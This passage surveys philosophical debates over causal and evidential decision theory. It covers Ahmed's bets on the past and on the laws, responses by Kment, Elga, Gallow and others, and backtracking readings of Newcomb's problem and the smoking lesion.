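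The $10 prize misleads her. To win it, she would have to raise her hand when the past and the laws determine that she lowers it, which would take a miracle. Ahmed shows this by relabelling the columns according to whether the laws of nature hold for the next few minutes, as Suzie is certain they will. Raising her hand is in effect a bet that pays $10 if something breaks the laws and loses $1 if nothing does. Lowering it pays $1 if the laws hold and loses $10 if they don't.

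Ahmed tried the case on people in philosophy seminars and in pubs, and everyone preferred Bet 2. This included the causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. One way to deny it is to exclude the two impossible outcomes, so that Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 gains $1. Ahmed answers that CDT does not allow this. Before she decides, Suzie has some credence that she will lower her hand and that P is true. Since P doesn't depend on what she does, she must give the same credence to "if I raised my hand, P would be true", and CDT weights the $10 outcome by that credence.

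Ahmed accepts that his case resembles Newcomb's problem with an unerring predictor, where CDT also leads to the option that certainly pays less, but he thinks his case is harder to dismiss. Many thoughtful people still favour two-boxing when the predictor is perfect, whereas he had found nobody who favours Bet 1. He also writes that only a "space cadet" would believe in the supernatural predictor, while plenty of sensible people believe in determinism.

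The same problem can arise without determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy and make it 80% likely that some proposition Q about the distant past is true if and only if Suzie lowers her hand. Raising her hand now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if Q is false. Lowering it pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if Q is false. Raising it is therefore $2 better whether or not Q is true. But she wins by raising it only if the 80% likely connection fails, so she has a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, and should expect to lose 20 cents. If she lowers it, she should expect to gain 20 cents.

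### The bet on the laws

In 2013 Ahmed published a second case in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*. Elga (2021) gives a simple version in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, correctly states the laws of nature. The agent must either raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D. She cares only about being right, and she thinks D is probably true, so it seems obvious that she should endorse it.

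Lewis's closest worlds give the opposite answer. The world where she endorses D and the world where she denies it share a past and differ in what she does. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws can't do that, so D is true in at most one of them. That leaves three possibilities:

| Where D is true | If she endorsed D, she would be | If she denied D, she would be |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the world where she endorses it | right | right |
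| Only in the world where she denies it | wrong | wrong |
| In neither world | wrong | right |

Denying D never does worse than endorsing it and sometimes does better, so under CDT even an agent who is 99% sure of D has no reason to endorse it. She has a reason to deny it as long as she gives some credence to the last row. This happens because, when D is true and she is about to endorse it, the miracle that would let her deny D would also make her denial true. Ahmed argued that CDT could avoid this result only through a change that implies incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true, and he invited readers to reject CDT for that reason.

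A causal decision theorist could drop the miracle and let the past differ slightly, as Dorr does. Kment shows that this gives the right answer to both of Ahmed's bets. If Suzie had raised her hand, the world in 10 million BC would have been a little different and P would have been false. And if D is true, it stays true whether the agent endorses it or denies it.

Kment then reverses Suzie's bet to defeat this approach. Suzie's P combines the *actual* laws with the imagined world's past. Kment's proposition instead says that the *actual* state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the imagined world's laws, determines that the agent doesn't raise her arm. The payoffs are the same as Suzie's. On Dorr's approach, all the imagined worlds have the same laws, so the new proposition has the same truth value in all of them, and raising the arm again comes out $9 better. Under determinism,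 anyone who raises it loses $1. A bookmaker who knows whether an agent holds the past or the laws fixed can always base the bet on the one she holds fixed.

Ahmed has a different complaint about the changed past. According to *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz's commentary on Ahmed's 2014 book, Ahmed objects to a decision theory that relies on non-causal counterfactual dependence.

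### Discarding some of the outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's worlds but tell the agent to ignore some of the conditionals. If she is certain that an act could lead to an outcome only by breaking the actual laws, she treats that outcome as irrelevant to the act and redistributes its weight among the others. Suzie is certain that raising her hand and winning $10 would break the laws, so the only relevant outcome of raising it is losing $1. The only relevant outcome of lowering it is gaining $1, so she takes Bet 2.

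Kment objects that the filter fails if the bet is changed slightly. Yesterday a coin with a 40% chance of heads landed out of Suzie's sight. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Since P is true only if she lowers her hand, she has a 40% chance of winning by raising it and a 60% chance by lowering it. But she could win or lose with either act without breaking the laws, so the filter removes nothing. The calculation then gives 0.6*p* + 0.4 for raising and 0.6*p* for lowering, so it favours raising her hand even though lowering it gives her the better chance of winning.

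The filter also doesn't settle the bet on the laws, as Sandgren and Williamson accept. In a later paper, *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, they offer two further responses. One is to use impossible worlds, where the agent acts differently even though the past and the laws are the same as ours. The other is to deny that the bet is a genuine decision, on the grounds that the conditionals linking acts to outcomes would change with the act. But it is hard to believe that someone has no real decision about what to say when a friend asks, "Is this theory true?" Kment adds that neither response solves the case with the coin.

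Joyce took a stricter position in 2016, in response to a variant of the bet on the past. He held that if the past and the laws allow only one act, the agent isn't really choosing, so she should weigh her options only on the supposition that the past and the laws allow both. Kment tests this with a bet on determinism. The first option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone nearly certain of determinism should surely take the first option, but if she sets determinism aside, the second is better by a dollar.

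### Kment's unaffected facts

Kment thinks that causal decision theorists are wrong about why causation matters to choice. He imagines two buttons, one on the agent's desk and one on Mary's. If anybody presses either button today, the world will improve tomorrow, and Mary is certain to press hers this evening. If the agent presses first, her act will cause the improvement, but she has no reason to press because the improvement will come anyway. On Kment's view, causation matters because it determines which facts an agent should take as given. These are all the facts that do not result from her decision, which he calls the *unaffected facts*. They include the laws of nature and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past.

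The agent should judge each act by what happens in worlds where she performs it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are. Under determinism, there is no such world for an act she won't perform. Lewis therefore uses the worlds that come closest, in which a miracle breaks the actual laws. Kment instead tells her to judge each act *on the assumption that it is possible given the unaffected facts*.

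In the bet on the past, this gives the answer almost everyone wants. Under determinism, if it is possible for Suzie to raise her hand given the actual past and laws, then that past and those laws determined that she would raise it, so P is false and she loses $1. If it is instead possible for her to lower it, P is true and she wins $1.

Kment's rule usually favours endorsing D in the bet on the laws as well, but not always. In one of his examples, the agent knows that a random device has picked one of three statements to be true:

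- With a probability of 60%, the deterministic theory is true, and the past and the laws determine that she denies it.
- With a probability of 10%, the theory is true, and they determine that she endorses it.
- With a probability of 30%, the theory is false, the laws are chancy, and she has a 1 in 7 chance of endorsing it.

To judge endorsing, she sets aside the 60% case, in which endorsing is impossible. The probability that the theory is true is then 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. To judge denying, she sets aside the 10% case, and the probability that the theory is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So she should deny the theory even though her credence in it is 70%. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but someone who thought the original bet refuted CDT because a person should say what she believes may not find it plausible.

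The rule also gives different recommendations in Newcomb's problem, depending on whether the agent thinks that the past and the laws determine her choice. If she is certain that they do, she should follow EDT and take one box, even if the predictor sometimes errs. If she is certain that they don't, she should follow CDT and take both. If she is unsure, she averages the two assessments. Kment considers an agent who is 50% confident that the opaque box is full and faces a predictor that is 99% accurate. Suppose she thinks that the past and the laws make one of the acts 99.99% likely without determining her choice. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

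Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising. Once she is certain of determinism, she can infer from the assumption that one-boxing is possible that she will one-box, so her credence that the box is full rises from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that the difference between 99.99% and 100% should matter so much, particularly since nobody can tell the two apart by observation. The rule also doesn't help with Ahmed's chancy version of the bet on the past, where it implies, as CDT does, that Suzie should raise her hand and expect to lose 20 cents.

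### Elga's dilemma

Kment gives up two-boxing in some cases, and Elga's paper suggests that causal decision theorists will find it hard to avoid giving up something similar. Elga, who describes himself as a causal decision theorist, pairs the bet on the laws with a case he calls "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus if she doesn't raise her hand. Nothing she does now affects 1900, so by the usual dominance reasoning she should keep her hand down and take the bonus, which corresponds to taking both boxes.

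Elga proves that an agent can't both endorse D in the bet on the laws and keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past, if she values each act by the average value of what would happen on the supposition that she does it. EDT, Gibbard and Harper's theory and most other versions of CDT all work in this way. Write P_R for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and P_K for those on the supposition that she keeps it down. The proof then fits on one line:

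P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_K(H) ≤ P_K(not D) < P_R(D).

The steps are:

- P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H), because if D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 together with D entailed that she would, so H is true.
- P_R(H) ≤ P_K(H), because otherwise a large enough prize would make it worth giving up the bonus and raising her hand.
- P_K(H) ≤ P_K(not D), because if H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false.
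- P_K(not D) < P_R(D), because she endorses D in the bet on the laws only if she is more likely to be right by endorsing it than by denying it.

A number can't be smaller than itself, so at least one assumption must be false. Newcomb on the past is a variant of Suzie's bet, and a causal decision theorist who agrees with Ahmed about Suzie has little reason to insist on keeping the hand down in this case. Elga finds all the assumptions attractive and does not say which to reject.

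Fusco answers that the agent need not bring the same credences to both problems. She treats the laws as a predictor, like an old roommate who can reliably guess what the agent will do. As the agent leans towards an act, she becomes more confident that the laws predicted it, and this can change how she values her options. Fusco draws on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which the agent keeps revising her credences as she deliberates. If the agent approaches the two problems with different credences, the probabilities in the second step of the proof differ from those in the last, and the proof does not go through.

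Changing the agent's credences can't save Lewis's construction, though, because in his closest worlds denying D does at least as well as endorsing it whatever she believes. Fusco also needs a way of supposing an act that holds D fixed, and she requires that supposing an act not change the agent's credence in anything the agent is certain it doesn't influence. But Elga shows that if the agent thinks D more likely than not, no way of supposing the act can leave both her credence in D and her credence in H unchanged. An agent persuaded by Fusco should presumably also raise her hand in Suzie's bet, and accept losing the dollar much as two-boxers accept losing the million.

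McNamara defends a more flexible, context-dependent version of CDT, in which the facts the agent holds fixed can vary from one decision to another. He argues that the classic formula doesn't adequately account for how the meaning of a counterfactual shifts with context, and that the counterexamples disappear once the theory does. To get Ahmed's bets right, the context would have to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, while in Newcomb's problem a two-boxer wants the contents of the box held fixed. Elga had considered a theory of this kind and thought it worth exploring. He warned that its defenders would have to say exactly how the decision determines what to hold fixed, and that this would be hardest for decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

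### Keeping both, but not together

Gallow tries to hold both the past and the laws fixed. He starts from causal models like Pearl's. Suppose someone could bet that the actual laws will be violated, but doesn't. Let B be 1 if she bets, M be 1 if a violation occurs, and W be 1 if she wins, with each 0 otherwise. Then W = B × M. In fact B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if she had bet, we set B to 1 and leave M at 0. W is then 0, so she would have lost. In a similar model with a variable for the initial conditions of the universe, those too would have been the same if she had bet.

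Gallow's rule for building models requires every combination of the variables' values to be possible. The past and the laws together rule out the bet, so no model can include variables for both along with B. Gallow can therefore say that the laws would have held, and that the past would have been the same, without saying that both would have been true together.

Gallow's method gives the right answer in the bet on the laws. If D is true, it would still have been true if the agent had denied it, so she would have been wrong. The method seems less successful with Suzie. A model with her choice, P and the payoff breaks none of his rules, and when we change the choice in that model, P stays as it was, so by this method Suzie should still think that raising her hand is $9 better.

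Schwarz lists eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, one of which concerns combined bets. Suppose someone is sure that nothing has violated the laws and sure what the initial conditions were. On Gallow's account, she should accept a favourable bet on the laws and a favourable bet on the initial conditions. But if somebody offers her a single bet that depends on both, no model covers it and the account gives no verdict. This looks like a serious gap, since she has no more reason to doubt the single bet than the separate ones.

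Schwarz also questions why M does not depend on B, given that on Lewis's ranking the closest worlds where she bets contain a miracle. Gallow answers that some of the closest worlds where she *doesn't* bet also contain one. Schwarz finds this baffling, because she actually doesn't bet, no violation actually occurs, and surely no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. Gallow defends the idea in the comments by arguing that if the actual world were always the single closest, every variable would count as a cause of any variable that takes a certain value only in the actual world.

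### Separating evidence from control

In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes holds that Lewis's followers run into trouble because they expect one relation to serve two purposes. People use counterfactuals to reason both about evidence and about what they can control. In her view, the counterfactuals suited to reasoning about evidence are often, but not always, relevant to reasoning about control.

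Her proposal is for the evidential use of counterfactuals. Suppose we ask what would have happened if Clare hadn't turned up at a café. We go back to the latest time at which her coming and her not coming were both reasonably probable, ideally about equally so, and ask what is probable given that she doesn't come. That time is before some mishap that might have delayed her, so it is probably true that she would have sent a text to explain. This requires no miracle, and the imagined past differs from the actual past only from the mishap onwards.

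Fernandes does not offer this as a rule for choosing, but an agent who used it as one would probably get both of Ahmed's bets right, because it allows only lawful histories. In every lawful history where Suzie raises her hand, P is false, and a true theory of the laws remains true whether or not anyone endorses it. In Newcomb's problem, the rule would often favour one-boxing. If the agent's brain on Monday already made two-boxing nearly certain, we would have to go back to before the forecast to find a time when she might have chosen either way, and in a history that runs from that time to one-boxing, she probably finds the box full. A two-boxer can accept this as a claim about evidence and still deny that the agent has any control over what is in the box.

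## Keeping the laws and changing the past

Fernandes uses lawful histories to reason about evidence. Other philosophers think that an agent in Newcomb's problem should also use them to decide what to do. When she considers taking one box, she imagines a different past that leads to one-boxing by the ordinary laws, without a miracle just before the choice. In this imagined history, the predictor examined that past before filling the box.

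### Building the other world

Suppose that she is about to take both boxes, that the predictor is perfect and that the opaque box is empty. She can build the one-boxing world in three steps:

1. Change the choice from two-boxing to one-boxing.
2. Find an earlier state of the world, from before the predictor examined her, that leads to one-boxing under the actual laws.
3. Run the laws forwards from that state, through the examination, the forecast and the filling of the box, until she chooses.

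If the forecast is wrong, she discards that past and tries another, because errors are impossible in this problem. In every remaining world, the box is full and she gets $1,000,000. The same method gives the sensible answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, since Suzie loses a dollar in every lawful world where she raises her hand.

The second step can be done in many ways. "She takes one box" describes a movement of her hands and leaves open nearly everything else, including most of what is going on in her brain. She may have read a persuasive essay on Sunday, her parents may have raised her to distrust free money, or a few signals in her brain may have been slightly different on Monday morning. Each of these pasts could lead to one-boxing without breaking the laws.

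She could choose the past that differs least overall from the actual one, the past that diverges from it latest, or a past that preserves some particular fact, such as her character. With a perfect predictor, which past she chooses doesn't affect the money, because the box is full in all of them. With a 99% predictor it can, because the smallest change that leads to one-boxing might be too slight for the predictor to detect. The predictor would then still forecast two-boxing, and the box would still be empty. So anyone who wants a full box in the imagined world needs a reason to rank the predictor's accuracy above closeness to the actual past.

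### Horgan's argument

The philosopher Terence Horgan offered such a reason in 1981. As Craig (1987) explains in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, Horgan starts from Lewis's view that closeness between worlds is vague and that context settles it. Lewis thought Newcomb's problem calls for the usual reading, which holds the past fixed, but Horgan thought it calls for a backtracking reading. On that reading, a world where the predictor is right is closer to ours than one that has exactly our past but where the predictor is wrong.

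He argues that the agent can ignore worlds in which the predictor errs when deciding, because she is virtually certain that it has predicted her choice correctly, whatever she chooses. The closest world in which she one-boxes is then one where the box is full, and the closest world in which she two-boxes is one where it is empty.

Two-boxers could appeal to the dominance argument to defend the usual reading. Horgan answers that nobody would accept that argument unless they were already keeping the contents of the box the same while varying the choice, so it can't be a reason for keeping them the same.

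He also presents a dilemma for Lewis's small miracle, which Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) take up in *The philosopher's paradox*. Imagine that a miracle turns a one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last moment. If the change doesn't affect the forecast, the predictor is wrong, contrary to its record. If it does, the box is empty and she gets only $1,000. The first half is less damaging than it looks, because a predictor with a 99% record in actual cases could still be wrong in one imagined case.

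Isaac Levi objected that Horgan had confused the probability of a choice given the forecast with the probability of the forecast given the choice. The first can be high when the second is low. In an invented example with 1,000 players, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 980, of whom 931 take one box, and two-boxing for the other 20, of whom 19 take both. Each kind of forecast is right 95% of the time. But of the 68 people who take both boxes, 49 (72%) were forecast to take one, so they find the million. One-boxers still do better on average, though by much less than in the standard problem.

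Horgan replied by stating the missing condition, which is that nearly everyone who took both boxes got $1,000 and nearly everyone who took one got $1,000,000. Craig points out that Nozick had already described earlier players this way, which seems to answer Levi.

Ellery Eells made a different objection. Horgan says that the agent's confidence in the predictor is independent of how she will choose. If this means that the predictor would be right whichever act she performed, Eells argued, then Horgan has assumed the backtracking reading he set out to defend. Horgan answered that he meant only that her confidence rests on the predictor's record, not on any belief about which act she will perform, and that she can notice this without using a counterfactual.

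### Horgan's stalemate

Horgan nevertheless came to think that neither side could win. He had asked two-boxers to defend their reading without relying on counterfactuals, but they can consistently refuse. They can say it is a basic truth about rational choice that one ought to take both boxes, and that this needs no further defence. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, because the dispute is precisely about how to read the counterfactuals.

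Horgan illustrated the one-boxer's position with a hungry prisoner who is due to die tomorrow and is certain that the predictor is right. One box contains a delicious meal. The predictor put a note that will free the prisoner in the other box only if it expected the prisoner to leave the meal. Horgan suspected that most two-boxers would reluctantly give up the meal. Craig takes the case to support the demand for an independent defence. It seems to show less than that, because whether the note is in the box is already settled, as it was with the million. The higher stakes make people feel more strongly that their fate depends on the choice, but a two-boxer can say that the feeling is mistaken.

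In his third essay on the problem, Horgan drops counterfactuals and relies on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which doesn't depend on evidence about which act the agent will perform. *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post that quotes the essays at length, objects that nobody could have such knowledge of the predictor's success. The post argues that to know the choice will match the forecast, an agent must know both of them or know of a mechanism that links them, and that a reliable enough mechanism would leave nothing to deliberate about. This doesn't seem right. A driver can know that the speedometer will match her speed without having decided how fast to drive. A mechanism could also work through the agent's deliberation, by detecting what will persuade her.

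According to the publisher's description of Horgan's *Essays on Paradoxes*, he later held that the ordinary concept of practical rationality contains standards that can conflict, and that they do conflict in Newcomb's problem. He would still take one box. He expects to regret either choice, and he would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty.

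### Does the choice cause the forecast?

If the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen differently, her choice can seem to change a forecast already made. J. L. Mackie, among others, objected that this sort of reasoning brings in backward causation, with a causal line from the choice back to yesterday's forecast and then forward to the box.

In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, Leong (2021) answers the objection, beginning with a student who is deciding whether to study for a test on Friday or go to the beach. The universe is deterministic, so the student concludes that the result was settled at the start of time and that studying is pointless.

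Leong distinguishes two ways of looking at the student's situation. *Raw reality* contains only what actually happens. Both the choice and the result are fixed there, and the result is fixed partly because the choice is. *Augmented reality* adds the counterfactuals the student constructs to decide. It contains a world where the student studies and passes and a world where the student goes to the beach and fails. The student mistakenly combines the fixed result from raw reality with the open choice from augmented reality.

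The worlds in this example have different futures. For Newcomb's problem, Leong proposes that constructed worlds can also have different pasts. The agent constructs such a world by changing her choice first and then working backwards to a past that fits it. In the finished world, her brain state still comes first and leads to the forecast, the money and the choice in the usual order, so her choice does not cause the past.

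This answers the charge that the imagined world contains backward causation, but it is less clear that it answers a philosopher who defines causation by comparing worlds. Gibbard and Harper call a state *causally independent* of a choice between two acts when it would hold under both acts or under neither. If the box would be full given one-boxing and empty given two-boxing, its contents are not causally independent of the choice by their definition. Leong says he can let someone call this backward causation and ask why it matters.

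Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the definition is wrong. Suppose someone's only chance in life to visit the zoo is today. If she goes, then a year ago she was one year away from going to the zoo. If she doesn't go, she wasn't. A fact about last year therefore depends on today's choice, yet the choice plainly has no effect on last year. The example refutes the definition but helps only a little with Newcomb's problem, because the fact about last year is really a fact about today, while the fact that a box contains a million dollars is not.

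A reader asked Leong why anyone needs augmented reality when they could just calculate what kind of student passes and what kind of agent gets rich. Leong replied that considering more than one possible raw reality already involves counterfactuals, since only one of them is real.

### Conditioning instead of constructing

An agent who follows EDT does consider several possibilities, but she doesn't have to suppose that anything is false. She starts with her credences about how things are. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will one-box, and that the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice:

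| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| She takes both | 0.99% | 98.01% |

To evaluate one-boxing, she sets aside the bottom row and rescales the top row so that it adds up to 100%. The probability that the box is full is then 0.99/1, or 99%. To evaluate two-boxing, she sets aside the top row and rescales the bottom one, which makes the probability that the box is full 0.99/99, or 1%. The expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 are calculated from these probabilities.

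Every possibility in the table is consistent with the laws and with the rules of the problem, so she never has to change a world's past to make it consistent. She also avoids having to choose one past, because she keeps all the histories that lead to one-boxing and weights each by how likely she thinks it is. The method fails, though, if she is completely certain that she will two-box, because the top row then adds up to zero and rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. Someone who constructs counterfactuals can still ask, even then, what would happen if she one-boxed.

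Lewis described the dispute in similar terms, in a passage quoted in Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). One-boxers, Lewis said, are convinced by the sentence "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Two-boxers accept that sentence but care about a different one, that if they *took* only one box they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Michael Dummett thought the two-boxer's sentence was suitable only in hindsight. After taking one box, a person may be entitled to say that taking both would have brought more. But before choosing, Dummett said, she would be a fool to disregard how likely it is that taking both will leave her with $1,000.

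Noonan's *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether the difference in grammar can matter so much. Even when the predictor never errs, a two-boxer has to say that either "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it" or "if I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted it" is false. Noonan doubts that English requires one of them to be false, since people often use such sentences in a backtracking way.

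### When the causal formula gives the evidential answer

Gibbard and Harper's formula uses the agent's credences about what *would* happen if she performed each act, but it doesn't specify how to read "would". If she reads it in Horgan's way, her credence that the box would be full if she one-boxed is 0.99, and her credence that it would be full if she two-boxed is 0.01. One-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so a formula devised to express CDT gives the same result as EDT.

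Dorst argues that the reading is required. The agent is confident that the predictor will be right in her own case. Dorst thinks she could hardly be so confident if she believed the predictor was wrong in a large share of nearby possible worlds, because for all she knows she is in one of those. So the predictor must be reliable across nearby worlds as well as in ours. If it is right in all of them, the closest world where she one-boxes is one where it predicted one-boxing, and the closest world where she two-boxes is one where it predicted two-boxing. Dorst assigns values of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to the four outcomes of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, so one-boxing has a value of 100 and two-boxing has a value of 10.

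The argument moves rather quickly from *most* nearby worlds to *all* of them. A two-boxer can agree that the predictor is right in the great majority of nearby worlds and still say that the closest world where she acts differently is an exception, because on Lewis's ranking that world contains a miracle after the forecast. Dorst admits that the case for reliability across nearby worlds is largely intuitive. Dorst concludes only that decision theorists who accept this reliability must either give up the counterfactual formula or admit that it sometimes favours one-boxing, and leans towards the second option.

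### Strange causation and common causes

Price tries to end the dispute by changing the account of causation. He starts from Lewis's view that a rational person's credence in an event should normally match its objective chance, so that someone who knows a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads. Lewis made an exception for people with direct information about the outcome. Someone with a reliable crystal ball, for example, should trust it. Price thinks this exception fits badly with Lewis's advice to two-box, because a Newcomb predictor also gives the agent unusual information about which outcome accompanies each act.

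Ned Hall suggests that the *chances* are strange when something like the crystal ball exists, so credence never has to ignore chance. Price proposes the same for causation. For him, a belief is causal because it guides the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. If one-boxing remains good evidence of a full box from the agent's own point of view, causation in that situation is strange, and CDT and EDT no longer disagree. Price therefore favours one-boxing in the most "supernatural" versions of the problem. In more realistic versions, he sides with the causal decision theorists and thinks that followers of EDT should do the same.

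In response to Mackie, Leong denies that one-boxing involves unusual causation, while Price accepts that it does. Price expects experts to call the proposal a verbal trick, and they have some reason to, since what we call a cause doesn't change whether the money was in the box yesterday. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz discusses Price's earlier claim that anyone who thinks the contents depend evidentially on the choice must also think they depend on it causally. If Price were right, nobody could understand Newcomb's problem as Nozick stated it. Schwarz thinks the important question is whether we can clearly understand such a situation, rather than whether one could easily arise.

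Viger and colleagues keep the ordinary notion of causation and look for a common cause. Because the predictor's success is no accident, they infer that something about the player's psychology causes both the forecast and the later choice. A rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are consistent with one another over time, and a choice that conflicted with all of them would not be rational.

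They compare the decision to a golf swing. The ball is already in the air during the follow-through, so a golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop as soon as she has hit it. If the shot is good, stopping won't spoil it, and if it is bad, following through won't help. But a golfer who plans to stop will hit bad shots, because people can't perform the first half of a good swing separately from the second. Likewise, the player can't count on giving the predictor the right impression unless she is going to leave the $1,000.

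The analogy works well as advice about what sort of player to be, but it is less convincing at the moment of choice. If a golfer could stop her swing after hitting a perfect shot, she would lose nothing by stopping. Coherence also doesn't favour one-boxing by itself, since a person who has believed in two-boxing all her life would act against her own psychology by taking one box.

In another of their cases, opening the $1,000 box sets off a mechanism that, 99% of the time, drops the million through a trap door. They suspect few two-boxers would open the box, and think Newcomb's problem is more like this case than two-boxers admit. But here opening the box causes the loss, so a two-boxer can leave the $1,000 alone without changing her theory.

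### The smoking lesion

A common cause can't be enough to justify one-boxing, because the smoking lesion problem has one too. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but some people have a gene (in other versions, a lesion) that both causes cancer and inclines them to smoke.

Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 carry the gene. All the carriers get cancer and nobody else does. There are 450 smokers among the carriers and 50 among the other 500 people. Smoking gives a person 1 unit of pleasure, and cancer takes away 1,000 units, the same ratio as $1,000 to $1,000,000.

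A careless backtracker who enjoys smoking imagines giving it up and looks for a past that leads there. Since 90% of non-smokers don't carry the gene, she settles on a past without it. Her calculation is then:

- smoking is worth 1 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899;
- not smoking is worth −0.1 × 1,000 = −100.

So she gives up smoking. But whether she carries the gene was settled before she was born, and abstaining can't change that. If she has a 50% chance of carrying it whatever she does, smoking is worth −499 and not smoking −500. She has given up a harmless pleasure to get good news about her genes. A simple application of EDT leads to the same mistake.

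### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT often reply that the agent has left out something she knows. Suppose that the gene makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, or "tickle", to smoke. If she feels the urge, she already has the bad news. Let 90% of the people with the urge carry the gene, and let those who resist it be just as likely to carry it as those who give in. Then:

- smoking is worth 1 − 900 = −899;
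- not smoking is worth −900.

Smoking is now better by one unit, because once she takes the urge into account, she learns nothing more about the gene from her choice. Statisticians say that the urge *screens off* the gene from the choice. A careful backtracker can use the same information. She knows she has the urge, so when she imagines abstaining, she must imagine a past that includes the urge and something else that makes her resist it. In that past, she is still 90% likely to carry the gene.

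Lewis objected that people don't always know their own motives and that an unconscious desire can move someone as much as a conscious one. *Against Newcomb* reports José Luis Bermúdez's reply that, to face the problem at all, the agent must know how much she values each outcome, and so must know that she likes smoking. This reply works only if the gene affects her choice through her desires. If the gene made her a careless reasoner, she could know all her desires and still learn something about the gene from her choice.

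For one-boxers, the greater danger is that the defence may also support two-boxing. Eells and Richard Jeffrey applied it to Newcomb's problem. They thought that whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. By the end of her deliberation she knows what these are, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

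Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, finds that Eells and Jeffrey don't explain clearly where the final beliefs in this argument come from. Skyrms, whose account of deliberation Fusco draws on, showed that deliberating as Eells and Jeffrey describe doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree. Huttegger's own models produce agreement more often, and leave a conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

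A one-boxer can answer Eells and Jeffrey by comparing people who feel the same way. Among smokers and non-smokers who report the same urge, the link between smoking and the gene disappears. But if the predictor is still right about 99% of the players who report the same beliefs, desires and leanings just before they choose, then the choice is evidence even for a player who knows her own mind, and the two problems really do differ. Viger and colleagues assume such a predictor, who notices signs that the player herself is unaware of.

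It disappears, however, if we strengthen the gene. In *Counterfactuals: Smoking Lesion vs. Newcomb's*, Leong considers a lesion that all smokers and no non-smokers have, alongside a perfect predictor. Most people still imagine a non-smoker taking up smoking without acquiring the lesion, but they may imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes and finding the million gone. Leong suggests that the links differ in strength. The lesion affects the brain through hormones, and we can easily imagine the hormones never arriving. It is much harder to imagine someone's brain deciding one way while they do the other, unless we add something new, such as a chip that overrides the brain.

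This may describe people's intuitions correctly, but it fits poorly with the demand for full consistency. A world where the lesion releases its hormones and they never arrive breaks the rules of this version, just as a mistaken forecast breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. A strict backtracker should say that if the smoker had abstained, she would not have had the lesion, and should advise her to abstain. The tickle defence doesn't help the backtracker avoid this conclusion, because nobody with the lesion resists the urge. The backtracker can either accept the conclusion or explain why she may hold the lesion fixed but not the forecast.

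### Worlds the agent cannot reach

Leong says that the different past belongs to "a version of me that would have made a different choice". A two-boxer can object that this version is in a different situation. If the agent's box is empty, the version of her who one-boxes and gets the million has a full one. The agent can't put herself in that situation by choosing, any more than the smoker can choose to have been born without the gene. Lewis made this complaint when he said that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million".

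Someone can raise this objection while accepting every backtracking counterfactual. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can agree that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently, and still rely on dominance. According to Viger and colleagues, his reason is that the actual past limits what we are free to do. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this combination fails.

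The objection also explains why two-boxers like to imagine a friend who can see inside the box and hopes that the agent will take both. Craig answers that if the predictor cannot err, a friend who sees the million already knows that the agent will take one box, and so has no other outcome to hope for.

The best reply to the objection is that, with a perfect predictor, the two-boxer's own comparison has the same fault. If the box is empty, the agent can't reach a world where she one-boxes and gets nothing, because the predictor would be wrong in that world. Horgan states the point in terms of power. The agent doesn't know which choice she will make, but she knows that she will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. She has no power to make the forecast false, so if she still has the power to take one box or both, the outcomes within her power are $1,000,000 and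 $1,000.

Horgan also gives the two-boxers' parallel argument that, whatever the box contains, taking both boxes gets the agent the better of the two outcomes within her power. But this assumes that she could take either option with the contents as they are, and one of those options would prove a perfect predictor wrong.

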